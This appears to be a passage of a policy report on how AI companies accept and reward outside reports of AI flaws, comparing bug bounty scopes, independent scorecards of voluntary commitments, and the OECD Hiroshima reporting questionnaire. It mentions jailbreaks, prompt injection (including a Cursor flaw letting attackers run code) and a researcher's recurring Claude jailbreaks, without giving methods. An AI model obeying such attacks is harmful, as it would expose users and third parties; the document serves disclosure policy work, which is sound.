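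Microsoft changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in the study, mostly to adjust how it evaluates reports and how much it pays for them. It publishes a severity table for AI flaws and explains unfamiliar attacks in its policy, which helps researchers predict whether a report will qualify. Meta lists circumstances that reduce a reward, such as an attack that gains only limited internal access. Meta also excludes AI problems that nobody can consistently reproduce.

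Amazon handles AI flaws within its ordinary programme. It regards some problems with a model's answers as "responsible AI usage" issues with no clear effect on an application's security, so a report that its chatbot leaks a customer's data would be much easier to submit than one that it gives biased advice. Nvidia, Apple and Adobe also add AI products or flaws to their existing policies. Piao and colleagues found no separate pricing or evaluation for AI flaws in this group, so a researcher can't easily tell how a company will judge an unusual one.

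Cohere offered an alternative channel for reporting AI problems but no rewards, as OpenAI did before its Safety Bug Bounty. Samsung, which joined the Seoul commitments, did not mention AI in its disclosure policy, although an AI flaw could still qualify under the general rules.

| Company | Treatment of AI reports by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Separate programme for abuse; accepts model extraction but not jailbreaks |
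| Microsoft | Own severity table for AI flaws; frequent changes to rewards |
| Meta | Welcomes AI reports but excludes problems that nobody can consistently reproduce |
| Amazon | Ordinary programme; content problems with no clear security effect do not qualify |
| Nvidia, Apple, Adobe | Ordinary programmes that name AI products or AI flaws |
| Cohere | Unpaid alternative channel for AI problems |
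| Samsung | General policy with no mention of AI |

### Disclosure policies across the industry

To find out whether the big companies' practices were typical, Piao and colleagues built a sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. The lists include companies that develop models, build applications on them or sell tools for machine learning, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website. The researchers looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

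Researchers found no public reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed some channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Another 40% of companies ran bug bounties, 16% had disclosure policies without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. Among companies that develop models, only 8% lacked a channel.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies, though 48% of model developers did. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages from these policies and agreed closely, which gives some confidence in the rest of their classifications.

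A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to the forms researchers use on their platforms. The 18% is therefore the share of companies that give clear instructions, and the share that would accept a report of a serious AI flaw is probably higher.

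The companies that did mention AI problems were far keener on reports that resemble ordinary security vulnerabilities. The researchers counted how often policies put each type of problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
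| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Just 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaking (27%) put it in scope. Most companies never addressed the question, so the study doesn't show how the rest of the industry would handle a jailbreak report. But the contrast with data access is large, and the companies' explanations suggest that it is deliberate.

Of 33 bug bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same amounts as for other vulnerabilities. Nine offered more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaws.

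The team also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. Changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies updated their policies. At least twenty did so in 2024, and thirteen of those added AI vulnerabilities to their scope. By August 2025, more than fifteen companies had made changes that year, seven of them addressing AI for the first time.

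This growth followed the White House commitments, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies that had made no pledge changed their policies too. Three of the nine active supporters said they followed frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima Code, which is some direct evidence that the pledges mattered. But they might have acted anyway, and OpenAI, for one, had started its bounty before any of the pledges existed.

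Because the study covers only published policies, it does not assess invite-only bounties with private scopes or count the problems companies found through their own testing. It also predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and the changes Anthropic made in 2026.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks and harmful content

Bug bounties work well when a company can repeat an attack, find its cause and fix it. Jailbreaks are often hard to repeat, trace and fix. A chatbot's output usually involves some randomness, so a prompt that produces bomb-making instructions today may produce a refusal tomorrow. Five companies in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI problems.

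Fixing a model's flaws is harder still. If a website shows one customer another's data, an engineer can usually correct the code and test the fix. A model's bad answer may come from patterns it learned across millions of documents, and blocking one wording of a question may leave many others that still produce it. OpenAI argued that model problems are a poor fit for bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

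This also makes it hard to decide whom to pay. Anthropic's bounty gives one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which is a sensible rule for ordinary bugs. But if fifty people find fifty prompts that make a chatbot insult someone, staff may have no good way to tell whether the prompts reveal one flaw or fifty.

Companies could receive an enormous number of reports. Finding a bug in a server takes some technical skill, but anyone with an account can ask a chatbot strange questions and report the worst answers. The February 2025 challenge produced over 300,000 exchanges from a few hundred people. Anthropic said it made the May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could reply promptly. A company that paid for every false or offensive answer could get so many reports that it would miss the important ones.

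Some companies also doubt that these problems are flaws. Seven told researchers that the behaviour they might report was expected, and eight wanted evidence of a measurable impact. Piao and colleagues compare the companies' position to that of a spell-checker's makers, whom nobody expects to stop the tool from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. On that view, when a person tricks a chatbot into writing something nasty, the harm is mostly limited to their own conversation.

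The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A model that helps someone make a weapon endangers people other than the user. A biased assessment of job applicants also harms others, and may do so even if the user hasn't tricked the model. Google's point about a "user's own session" is a fair reason to dismiss a report of a rude poem, but it doesn't settle these cases.

Companies have also worked around some of the practical difficulties. OpenAI allows for randomness by requiring an agent attack to work at least half the time rather than every time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used fixed lists of questions to decide whether a jailbreak is universal, which limits disputes over who has won. A company does not have to retrain its whole model after each report if it can improve a separate classifier that screens dangerous requests.

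These methods suit narrow dangers that a company can define in advance. It's much harder to write a list of questions that captures sycophancy, bad medical advice or bias in every language. Some companies have still tried to cover bias. Skyscanner, the travel search company, gives bounty researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias, and Piao and colleagues found companies adding payments for reports of bias or content misuse in 2024.

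Critics of the exclusions have a strong point, because the excluded problems make up a large share of recorded incidents. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents involving companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% and misinformation for 15%, yet only 5% of the 264 companies studied accepted reports of such problems under their disclosure policies. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours visible failures over quiet security breaches, so the true shares may be different. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that companies invite few reports about a common kind of harm.

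Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety reports, monitoring of trends, and sharing of company data that outside researchers can study, but they do not conclude that every company should pay for reports. This seems a reasonable minimum. The practical difficulties justify keeping most content problems out of a security bounty, but companies should still provide a useful place to report them. A researcher who spends weeks testing a chatbot for bias is still much less likely to be paid than one who finds a faulty login page.

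Unpaid reporting routes also depend on companies responding. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, relays a complaint from a researcher who had worked with colleagues at CERT/CC's parent institute on seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude, and the researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked both as resolved. The researcher says that one worked again with the same prompts shortly before the company's stock market listing in November, and that Anthropic did not answer later messages. This is one researcher's account, and a jailbreak can return when a company changes a model or its safeguards, so Anthropic may have fixed the original problem. Anthropic's bounty policy sets a deadline for acknowledging submissions but none for fixing jailbreaks that people report by e-mail.

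## How independent researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of whether companies kept their White House promises. They found that by the end of 2024, only eight of the 16 companies had published evidence of a bounty that met either part of the commitment on outside reporting. The companies averaged 34.4% on that commitment, compared with 53.3% overall. The average is low partly because the researchers gave full marks only to companies that did both parts, though the White House text offers them as alternatives. If one part is enough, the average rises to 50%, and all seven companies that joined in July 2023 pass.

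### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The White House text has no test for whether a company has kept a commitment, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They turned each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the questions cover outside reporting: whether a company has established bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it includes AI systems in an existing bug bounty. With 16 companies, that made 480 scores.

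The researchers used only material that the companies had published, including model documentation, blog posts and bounty pages, with a cut-off of 31 December 2024. To find more, they ran the same query for every company and question through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the pages it returned. They left out press reports, leaks and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

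Two of the four researchers scored every item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four then discussed the other 117. This agreement is modest for yes-or-no questions, though the researchers call it substantial. Companies ended up with points on 53% of the items, and two people giving out points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

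Each question counts equally toward a company's overall score, so outside reporting accounts for 2 of the 30 points, compared with 7 for public reporting on models. IBM scored zero on outside reporting and still finished with the average score, 53.3%.

### Eleven points out of 32

Four companies earned the point for establishing a bounty, contest or prize, and seven earned the point for adding AI to an existing bounty. That makes 11 of 32 possible points, or 34.4%.

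| Companies | New bounty, contest or prize | AI in existing bounty | Score from Wang and colleagues | Result if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 100% | Pass |
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta | No | Yes | 50% | Pass |
| Inflection | Yes | No | 50% | Pass |
| Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | 0% | Fail |

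So few points were available that a single scoring decision moves the average for outside reporting by about three percentage points. Only the commitment to protect model weights had a lower average, at 22.9%. Red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges averaged about 35%, just above outside reporting, which would have passed both if any one company had earned one more point.

The overall average of 53.3% is also slightly inflated by points that companies received automatically. Eight companies received all four points for watermarking because their main models don't produce images or audio, and Palantir received three points for protecting model weights because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models. Without those 35 points, the overall average would be about 50%, still well above the average for outside reporting.

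Scores for outside reporting varied widely between companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Together they earned 9 of a possible 12 points. The other ten companies earned 2 of a possible 20, one each for Adobe and Inflection.

### If either option is enough

Under a literal scoring, in which either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies would pass. These are the same eight that earned at least one point before, so the change would raise the scores of the five companies with half marks but wouldn't help any company that scored zero.

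Wang and colleagues explain that Google missed the first point because it "did not establish bounties but has an existing bug bounty that includes AI systems". They give almost the same reason for Adobe. On a literal reading of the pledge, a company could keep its promise by including AI systems in an existing bounty. Meta's existing bounty for privacy and security problems included its large language models, and Amazon's programme accepted reports on generative AI. These four companies would have needed a second programme to get full marks.

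An extra point would raise Google's score from 23 to 24 out of 30, or 80%, the same as Anthropic's. Amazon and Meta would rise from 66.7% to 70%, and Adobe from 36.7% to 40%. The average across all the commitments would hardly change.

On the literal reading, all seven companies that made the commitments in July 2023 pass, but only Adobe passes among the nine that joined later. Having less time explains little of this difference, since the companies that joined in September 2023 still had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better, though any company with an AI product could have added that product to a bounty program.

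Scoring the two options separately did not reliably distinguish companies that pay for reports of unsafe model behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities from those that pay only for the latter. The researchers cite the same August 2024 announcement for both of Anthropic's points and the April 2023 launch of OpenAI's bounty for both of OpenAI's. In effect, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned two points for one programme, while Google earned one. There is still a case for separate scores, because a company that pays for both kinds of report has done more, and a single pass mark would hide that.

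Under a stricter test, a company would pass only if it paid outsiders for reports of unsafe model behaviour, the example in the first option. In mid-2024 Transformer reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. OpenAI directed such reports to a form and did not pay for them. Of the eight companies that pass on the literal reading, Anthropic has the clearest record of paying for such reports by the end of 2024.

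### Disputed cases

OpenAI's full marks are the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the second point because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues". But at the time, the bounty excluded the behaviour of OpenAI's models. The researchers' criteria for the first point also require a bounty to reward reports of model vulnerabilities and safety issues. If OpenAI lost both points, its overall score would fall from 25 to 23 out of 30, and Anthropic would take first place.

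OpenAI could still claim to have kept the promise through the second option, even if the researchers awarded the point for the wrong reason.

Salesforce said publicly that it had met the commitment through a bounty intended to prevent "AI-powered cyber threats". An attack that uses AI to break into Salesforce differs from a flaw in Salesforce's own AI. The researchers found no statement that the bounty covered the company's AI systems, and gave Salesforce a zero. Salesforce may have accepted reports of AI flaws anyway, as some companies do when their policies don't mention AI, but a researcher could not have known that from reading the policy.

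Apple's zero is more doubtful. Apple had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it built to process AI requests privately. Wang and colleagues decided that this extension did not cover AI systems. Yet they gave Apple a point for advancing privacy partly because of the same servers, which they described as "designed for private AI processing". The White House text mentions AI systems as well as models, and servers that run a model are arguably part of such a system. Apple's bounty would still have been little use to someone who had found a jailbreak.

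Cohere earned no point for its invite-only bounty on Bugcrowd because the researchers could not find enough information to judge what happened in it. Anthropic earned a point for a safety bounty that was also invite-only, so being closed to the public did not in itself rule out a point. Anthropic had published much more about its programme than Cohere had. But Inflection also earned a point, for a closed pilot that invited security researchers to look for vulnerabilities, which looks inconsistent with Cohere's result. The evidence for Inflection's pilot comes from a 2023 policy document, which cannot show whether the pilot was still running at the end of 2024.

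Scale AI offered a prize fund for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for testing AI models. The company got no point because the prizes did not reward people for disclosing weaknesses. This seems right, since a question that a model can't answer doesn't necessarily reveal anything unsafe.

On the literal reading, counting Apple and Cohere would raise the number of companies that pass from eight to ten. Treating Inflection as strictly as Cohere would instead reduce the number to seven.

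### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they did not find adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have taken some action. Companies may have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for a low score on bounties, because outsiders cannot take part in a programme they don't know about. The researchers make this point and say it is why the low scores surprised them. The argument works well for public bounties, but a company with a private programme can contact the people it wants and has less need to advertise.

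A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how good a programme is. Inflection's closed pilot and Google's public bounty both earned 50%, though many more people could use Google's. According to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an article from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, developers that include AI in their bounties often restrict the scope. The scores also don't measure whether staff answer reports or fix the flaws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores can lose valuable information, and they published their reasons for every score so that others could apply different criteria.

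Amazon's point depends on a bounty page that the researchers opened in May 2025, almost five months after the cut-off date, so the page may describe a scope that Amazon adopted in the meantime.

Even an accurate score would not show that the pledge caused a company to act. After making the commitments, Google announced rewards for reporting attacks on generative AI in a 2023 post called *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, which suggests a connection. But Google already ran a large bounty and might have added AI to it anyway. To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to compare companies that made them with similar companies that did not, before and after July 2023. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once and included only companies that had made the commitments.

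### Scores that are now out of date

Several companies have changed their programmes since the end of 2024. By August 2025, Apple's disclosure policy named AI products or flaws, according to Piao and colleagues. Apple already paid for reports, so it would probably now earn the point for including AI in an existing bounty, bringing the number of companies that pass to nine. Nvidia's policy had also begun to mention AI by then, but that would earn the point only if Nvidia offered a reward.

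OpenAI's full marks are easier to justify now that it pays for some reports of harmful agent behaviour and for certain jailbreaks. Cohere's score of zero still looked fair in August 2025, because its separate channel for AI problems offered no reward.

People who look for jailbreaks are still dissatisfied, even though there are more bounties. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argued that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to a developer. It said that where a route exists, the developer usually requires an overly broad non-disclosure agreement and grades reports by criteria that outsiders can't see. The complaint about secrecy fits OpenAI's biology programme, which requires such an agreement. The complaint about grading fits Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme less well, because Anthropic had published a draft severity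 scale in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also accept jailbreak reports that they don't pay for, so the problem at those two companies is more how they handle reports than whether outsiders can send them.

### Checks made in 2024

In *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* (2024), Adam Jones examined the companies' reporting processes as of February that year and submitted test reports to see whether they worked. The assessment covered promises to the UK government as well as the White House. The UK had asked for clear, user-friendly ways to report "model vulnerabilities", a term that included jailbreaks, bias and potential for misuse.

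Most companies scored poorly. A company that only listed an e-mail address and answered queries would have scored 17 points and finished in the top five. Companies handled ordinary security reports better than reports about models, and those that used one process for both did better than those with separate processes. Jones could find every company's press contact within minutes, which suggests that companies know how to publish a working address when they want people to use it.

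Jones gave Google and Nvidia perfect scores and found Nvidia's contact point for model problems exceptionally clear and easy to use. But Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia zero for outside reporting because they found no bounty. Both scores could be correct, since Nvidia had made flaws easy to report but offered no reward, and the White House commitment is about incentives. A working contact address may still be more useful than a bounty to someone who wants a flaw fixed, if the bounty doesn't cover that flaw.

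In July 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original companies what they had done about each one. All but Inflection replied. Her article for MIT Technology Review, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, also included comments from outside researchers. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on outside reporting, information sharing and public reporting. It relied on short replies from the companies and did not include the nine that joined later. Outside reporting was also a weak area in the later scores.

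The Federation of American Scientists was harsher in 2024, saying that few of the companies had kept the promise on outside reporting almost a year after making it, though it acknowledged that some paid researchers for certain findings. It urged Congress to set up bounties for AI safety and to protect people who study generative AI platforms. Its verdict is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the promise, under which all of the first seven companies had met it by the end of that year. The verdict makes more sense as a judgement on how little of the promise's wider purpose they had achieved.

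### Two indexes from December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and practices. OpenAI disclosed enough to meet the indicator on AI bug bounties, but Anthropic did not. This was unusual, because Anthropic met almost every other indicator that OpenAI met, and several that OpenAI did not.

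The result seems to contradict the full marks that Anthropic had received from Wang and colleagues, especially as Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects. By December 2025 Anthropic had been paying for jailbreaks for well over a year. One possible reason for the difference is that the index measures disclosure, and Anthropic ran most of its jailbreak bounties by invitation, while OpenAI had a public bounty with published rules. Another is that Anthropic did not prepare its own report for the index that year, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves and may have missed something.

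In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues report that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The average score fell from 58 to about 41. Some of that fall reflects new and tougher indicators, so it doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. But the researchers also found cases where a company had stopped publishing information it used to provide.

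IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It missed only five indicators, so it may well have met the one on bug bounties. If it did, the zero that Wang and colleagues gave it is also out of date.

The *AI Safety Index* (2025) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Such frameworks cover what companies themselves report, mostly to governments, so a company without one could still run a good bounty.

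Much of the other evidence in that part of the index concerns information that companies send out. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of people they caught misusing their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement could help one company learn of a jailbreak that an outsider reported to another, but the Future of Life Institute says it is unclear how companies use it.

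The institute measured these practices against a European rule stricter than any of the three pledges. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give users and other outsiders clear channels for reporting serious incidents. They must then inform the authorities of an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The rule covers harm from serious incidents, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet used might not qualify.

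### The Seoul companies

None of the assessments described here scored the companies on the Seoul reporting clause. METR counted published safety policies, but that count doesn't show whether the Seoul companies encourage outside reports.

The White House scores fill part of the gap, since ten companies made both sets of commitments. On the literal reading, seven of them had a qualifying bounty at the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the Seoul clause, companies pledged incentives without specifying any, so these seven probably kept that pledge too. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia scored zero, though Nvidia did not join the Seoul commitments until February 2025.

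Researchers know much less about the ten companies that made only the Seoul commitments. xAI is the best studied of them. It scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index, tied for the lowest, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that it systematically shares information about incidents with other companies. xAI's lack of transparency makes it harder to tell whether the company rewards outside reports, but it is not evidence that the company refuses them.

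Nine of the twenty Seoul companies are based outside the United States. Researchers have looked at some aspect of reporting or disclosure at four of these:

| Company | Country | Who assessed it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Canada | Wang and colleagues; Piao and colleagues | Invite-only bounty with few public details at the end of 2024; unpaid channel for AI problems by August 2025 |
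| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Piao and colleagues | General disclosure policy with no mention of AI by August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | Wan and colleagues | One of the three lowest transparency scores in 2025, after a fall of 37 points |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | Future of Life Institute | Emergency plans for AI safety incidents, according to the company |

Z.ai gave the institute a fairly detailed account of its emergency measures. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had run at least one live emergency drill, and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. It also has contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk. These measures would help Z.ai respond to a serious flaw once it knew about the flaw, whoever found it, but they don't show whether an outsider could easily report one to the company.

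Chinese companies also have legal duties that the American ones do not. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI in China to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these duties don't directly concern catastrophic risks. The duties may make a company act faster on a report of banned content, but they don't encourage outsiders to look for flaws.

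Stanford CRFM found that US companies scored higher on average than the others in the transparency index, partly because they disclosed more about how people can hold them accountable. But the index included only four companies from outside the United States, and of these only Mistral had made the Seoul commitments. The non-US average may not hold for Naver in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, or 01.AI and MiniMax in China, because neither index scored those five.

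## How the OECD questionnaire asks about outside reporting

Unlike the scores from outside researchers, the OECD reporting framework relies on organisations to describe their own practices in a voluntary questionnaire based on the Hiroshima Code. The first version, from February 2025, dealt with outside reporting mainly in two questions that also covered other subjects. Version 2.0, from May 2026, separates the subjects and asks for links to reporting channels. Neither version asks how many reports a company receives or which kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

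### From the G7's request to the launch

The Hiroshima Code originally included no way to tell who followed it. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop one. Their working group on digital technology then asked the OECD for ways to monitor organisations' voluntary use of the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD presented a draft questionnaire, which 20 organisations from ten countries tested between 9 July and 6 September. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that audit AI systems.

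Some companies helped shape the questionnaire they later answered. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the contributors. Companies know best what they can realistically answer, but they also benefit from questions that are easy to answer well.

The G7 agreed on the questions and basic procedure at the end of 2024, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All 13 filed in 2025, though Amazon's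 report did not appear until 31 October, more than six months after the first deadline of 15 April.

### How an organisation files a report

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.

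The OECD supplies the questions as a Word document so that staff in different departments can draft answers together before someone enters the final versions in an online form. The OECD estimated that the first version of the questionnaire would take three to four hours, depending on how much coordination it needed. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants and found that the effort varied. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments.

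The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. "Not applicable" seems to count as an answer, since Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations had used it for more than one question. OECD staff then confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers.

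The OECD then publishes the full report on its website under the organisation's name. Beside the list of reports, it warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what is submitted. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential information, so a company has a legitimate reason not to mention a private bounty.

An organisation that completes the questionnaire and commits to the Code appears under the "HAIP Brand", with its name and logo on the OECD's site. The OECD stresses that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It expects a new report at least every 12 months and can remove an organisation that falls behind, gives information the OECD does not believe is accurate, or acts inconsistently with its report. Because the OECD does not check the substance of reports, it would usually need someone else to notice such inaccuracies or inconsistencies.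 For example, if a company wrongly wrote that it answers every report of a flaw within three days, a researcher who had waited much longer for a reply would be the most likely to notice.

### Two crowded questions in the first version

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, and most questions had an open text box. Two questions in the opening section, on identifying risks, dealt most directly with outside reporting.

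Question 1(e) in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* combines three subjects. It asks whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risks, and with what caveats; whether "a diverse set of stakeholders" can use its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents; and whether it has incentive programmes for "responsible disclosure". Question 1(f) asks whether and how the organisation uses independent outside experts, and whether it has mechanisms to receive reports from third parties.

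An organisation could fill the box for 1(e) with a page about benchmarks and a sentence about its bug bounty, without saying who can use its reporting channels. The report would probably still pass the OECD's check for completeness because the box would not be empty. A reader could not tell whether the organisation had no public channel or had just not mentioned it.

A company can easily leave unsolicited reports out of its answer to question 1(f), because it can answer truthfully and at length about the experts it hires. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, answers "Yes" to 1(f) and then covers outside experts, a research fund and sharing between companies, but lists the reward programme for outside reporters under 1(e).

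The two questions follow the second action of the Hiroshima Code but are slightly broader. Question 1(e) covers channels for reporting incidents as well as vulnerabilities. The question about incentives also covers "risks", which could easily include biased answers or dangerous advice. This breadth is of limited use because companies don't have to say which problems they accept. A company could answer the question about incentives by saying it runs a bug bounty, even if it rejects every jailbreak report.

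Several other questions relate to outside reporting. A company had to say whether it uses incident reports to identify risks (1(d)), how it manages vulnerabilities (2(g)(iii)), how it shares information about them with others (4(e)) and whether it reports information about incidents publicly (4(f)). A reader trying to understand one company's approach might have to combine half a dozen answers. About a third of the reports that Bogen and colleagues studied relied on cross-references to earlier answers.

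None of the 39 questions covers the number of outside reports, the scope of a programme, response times, the size of payments or legal protection for researchers. A company could volunteer this information in the text boxes. But a researcher deciding whether to test a chatbot for bias would need to know the programme's scope and legal protections in particular, and could not count on finding either in a completed report.

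### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. To encourage more organisations to take part, especially small and medium-sized ones, it combined tick-boxes with text boxes, where the old version had relied mostly on free text. The new version has 31 numbered questions, but many have several parts, so it is not as much shorter than the old one as readers might expect from the question count.

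The OECD's new questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, gives the same list of questions to model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). Labels show which roles each question is for. The main questions about outside reporting are labelled for model developers and application developers, and other organisations answer them "where relevant". A bank that runs a customer service chatbot might therefore skip them, although its customers could be the first to notice that the chatbot gives bad advice.

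| Subject | First version | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports from third parties | Part of 1(f), with outside expertise | Question 3, with separate options for receiving reports, sharing them, or both | Split from outside expertise |
| Who can use the channels | Part of 1(e), with no list of groups | 3A lists 12 groups, with access "always" or "ad hoc" | Split and expanded |
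| Where to send a report | Not asked | 3B asks for web addresses or instructions | Added |
| Incentives | Part of 1(e) | Question 4 lists seven types; 4A asks for links or details | Split and expanded |
| Legal protection | Not asked | One option in question 4 combines a disclosure programme with safe harbor | Added in part |
| Managing vulnerabilities | 2(g)(iii), open text | Question 12 lists practices, including bounties and recognition for outside finders | Options added |
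| Publishing information about incidents | Direct question in 4(f) | "Publicly" is one option in 3C, on sharing information in general | Direct question dropped |
| Number of reports, scope, response times, size of payments | Not asked | Not asked | None |

Risk metrics and outside expertise used to be in the same boxes as outside reporting but are now mostly under question 2, so a company can no longer answer a question about its reporting channels by describing its benchmarks.

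The most useful additions are the requests for links in 3B and 4A. If every large developer gave a working link, the OECD's collection of reports would also serve as a directory of places to report flaws, and knowing where to send reports is one part of standardised reporting. Readers could also use the links to check a company's answers against its own rules.

The tick-boxes don't show clearly whether outsiders can report flaws to a company. Question 3 covers both receiving and sharing reports, and in the table in 3A companies tick the groups that "reporting mechanisms may be accessible to". A tick for "academia / researchers" could mean that academics can report flaws to the company, that the company sends reports to academics, or both. The table also includes the company's own employees, who are not third parties.

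Question 4 has a similar problem. Its options include paid rewards and recognition, which can encourage outsiders to report flaws, but also "internal incentives and culture" and the hiring of red-teamers. A company could tick the last two without offering anything to people who report flaws uninvited. There is no "no" option, so companies that offer no incentives have to choose "not applicable", as do companies that think the question is irrelevant to their business.

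The option on legal protection reads "Vulnerability Disclosure Programs (VDPs) with safe harbor/liability protection". A company that has a disclosure policy but makes no promise about lawsuits meets only part of this description, so it might tick the box, leave it blank or explain its policy under "other". A ticked box also does not show whether the protection covers people who test for bias, or whether the company promises not to suspend researchers' accounts.

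The question on incentives referred to "vulnerabilities" in the first version, but version 2.0 changed this to "systemic vulnerabilities" without defining the term. A company might take this to exclude an ordinary bug in a single product. The OECD probably didn't mean that, since the first option in the list is a bug bounty.

Question 12 comes closest to covering standardised reporting of conventional security flaws. One of its options is a disclosure programme that follows recognised standards such as ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, which deal with receiving and handling vulnerability reports. The questionnaire has no equivalent for jailbreaks or biased answers, and it has no question about whether a company uses the same reporting form or severity scale as other companies.

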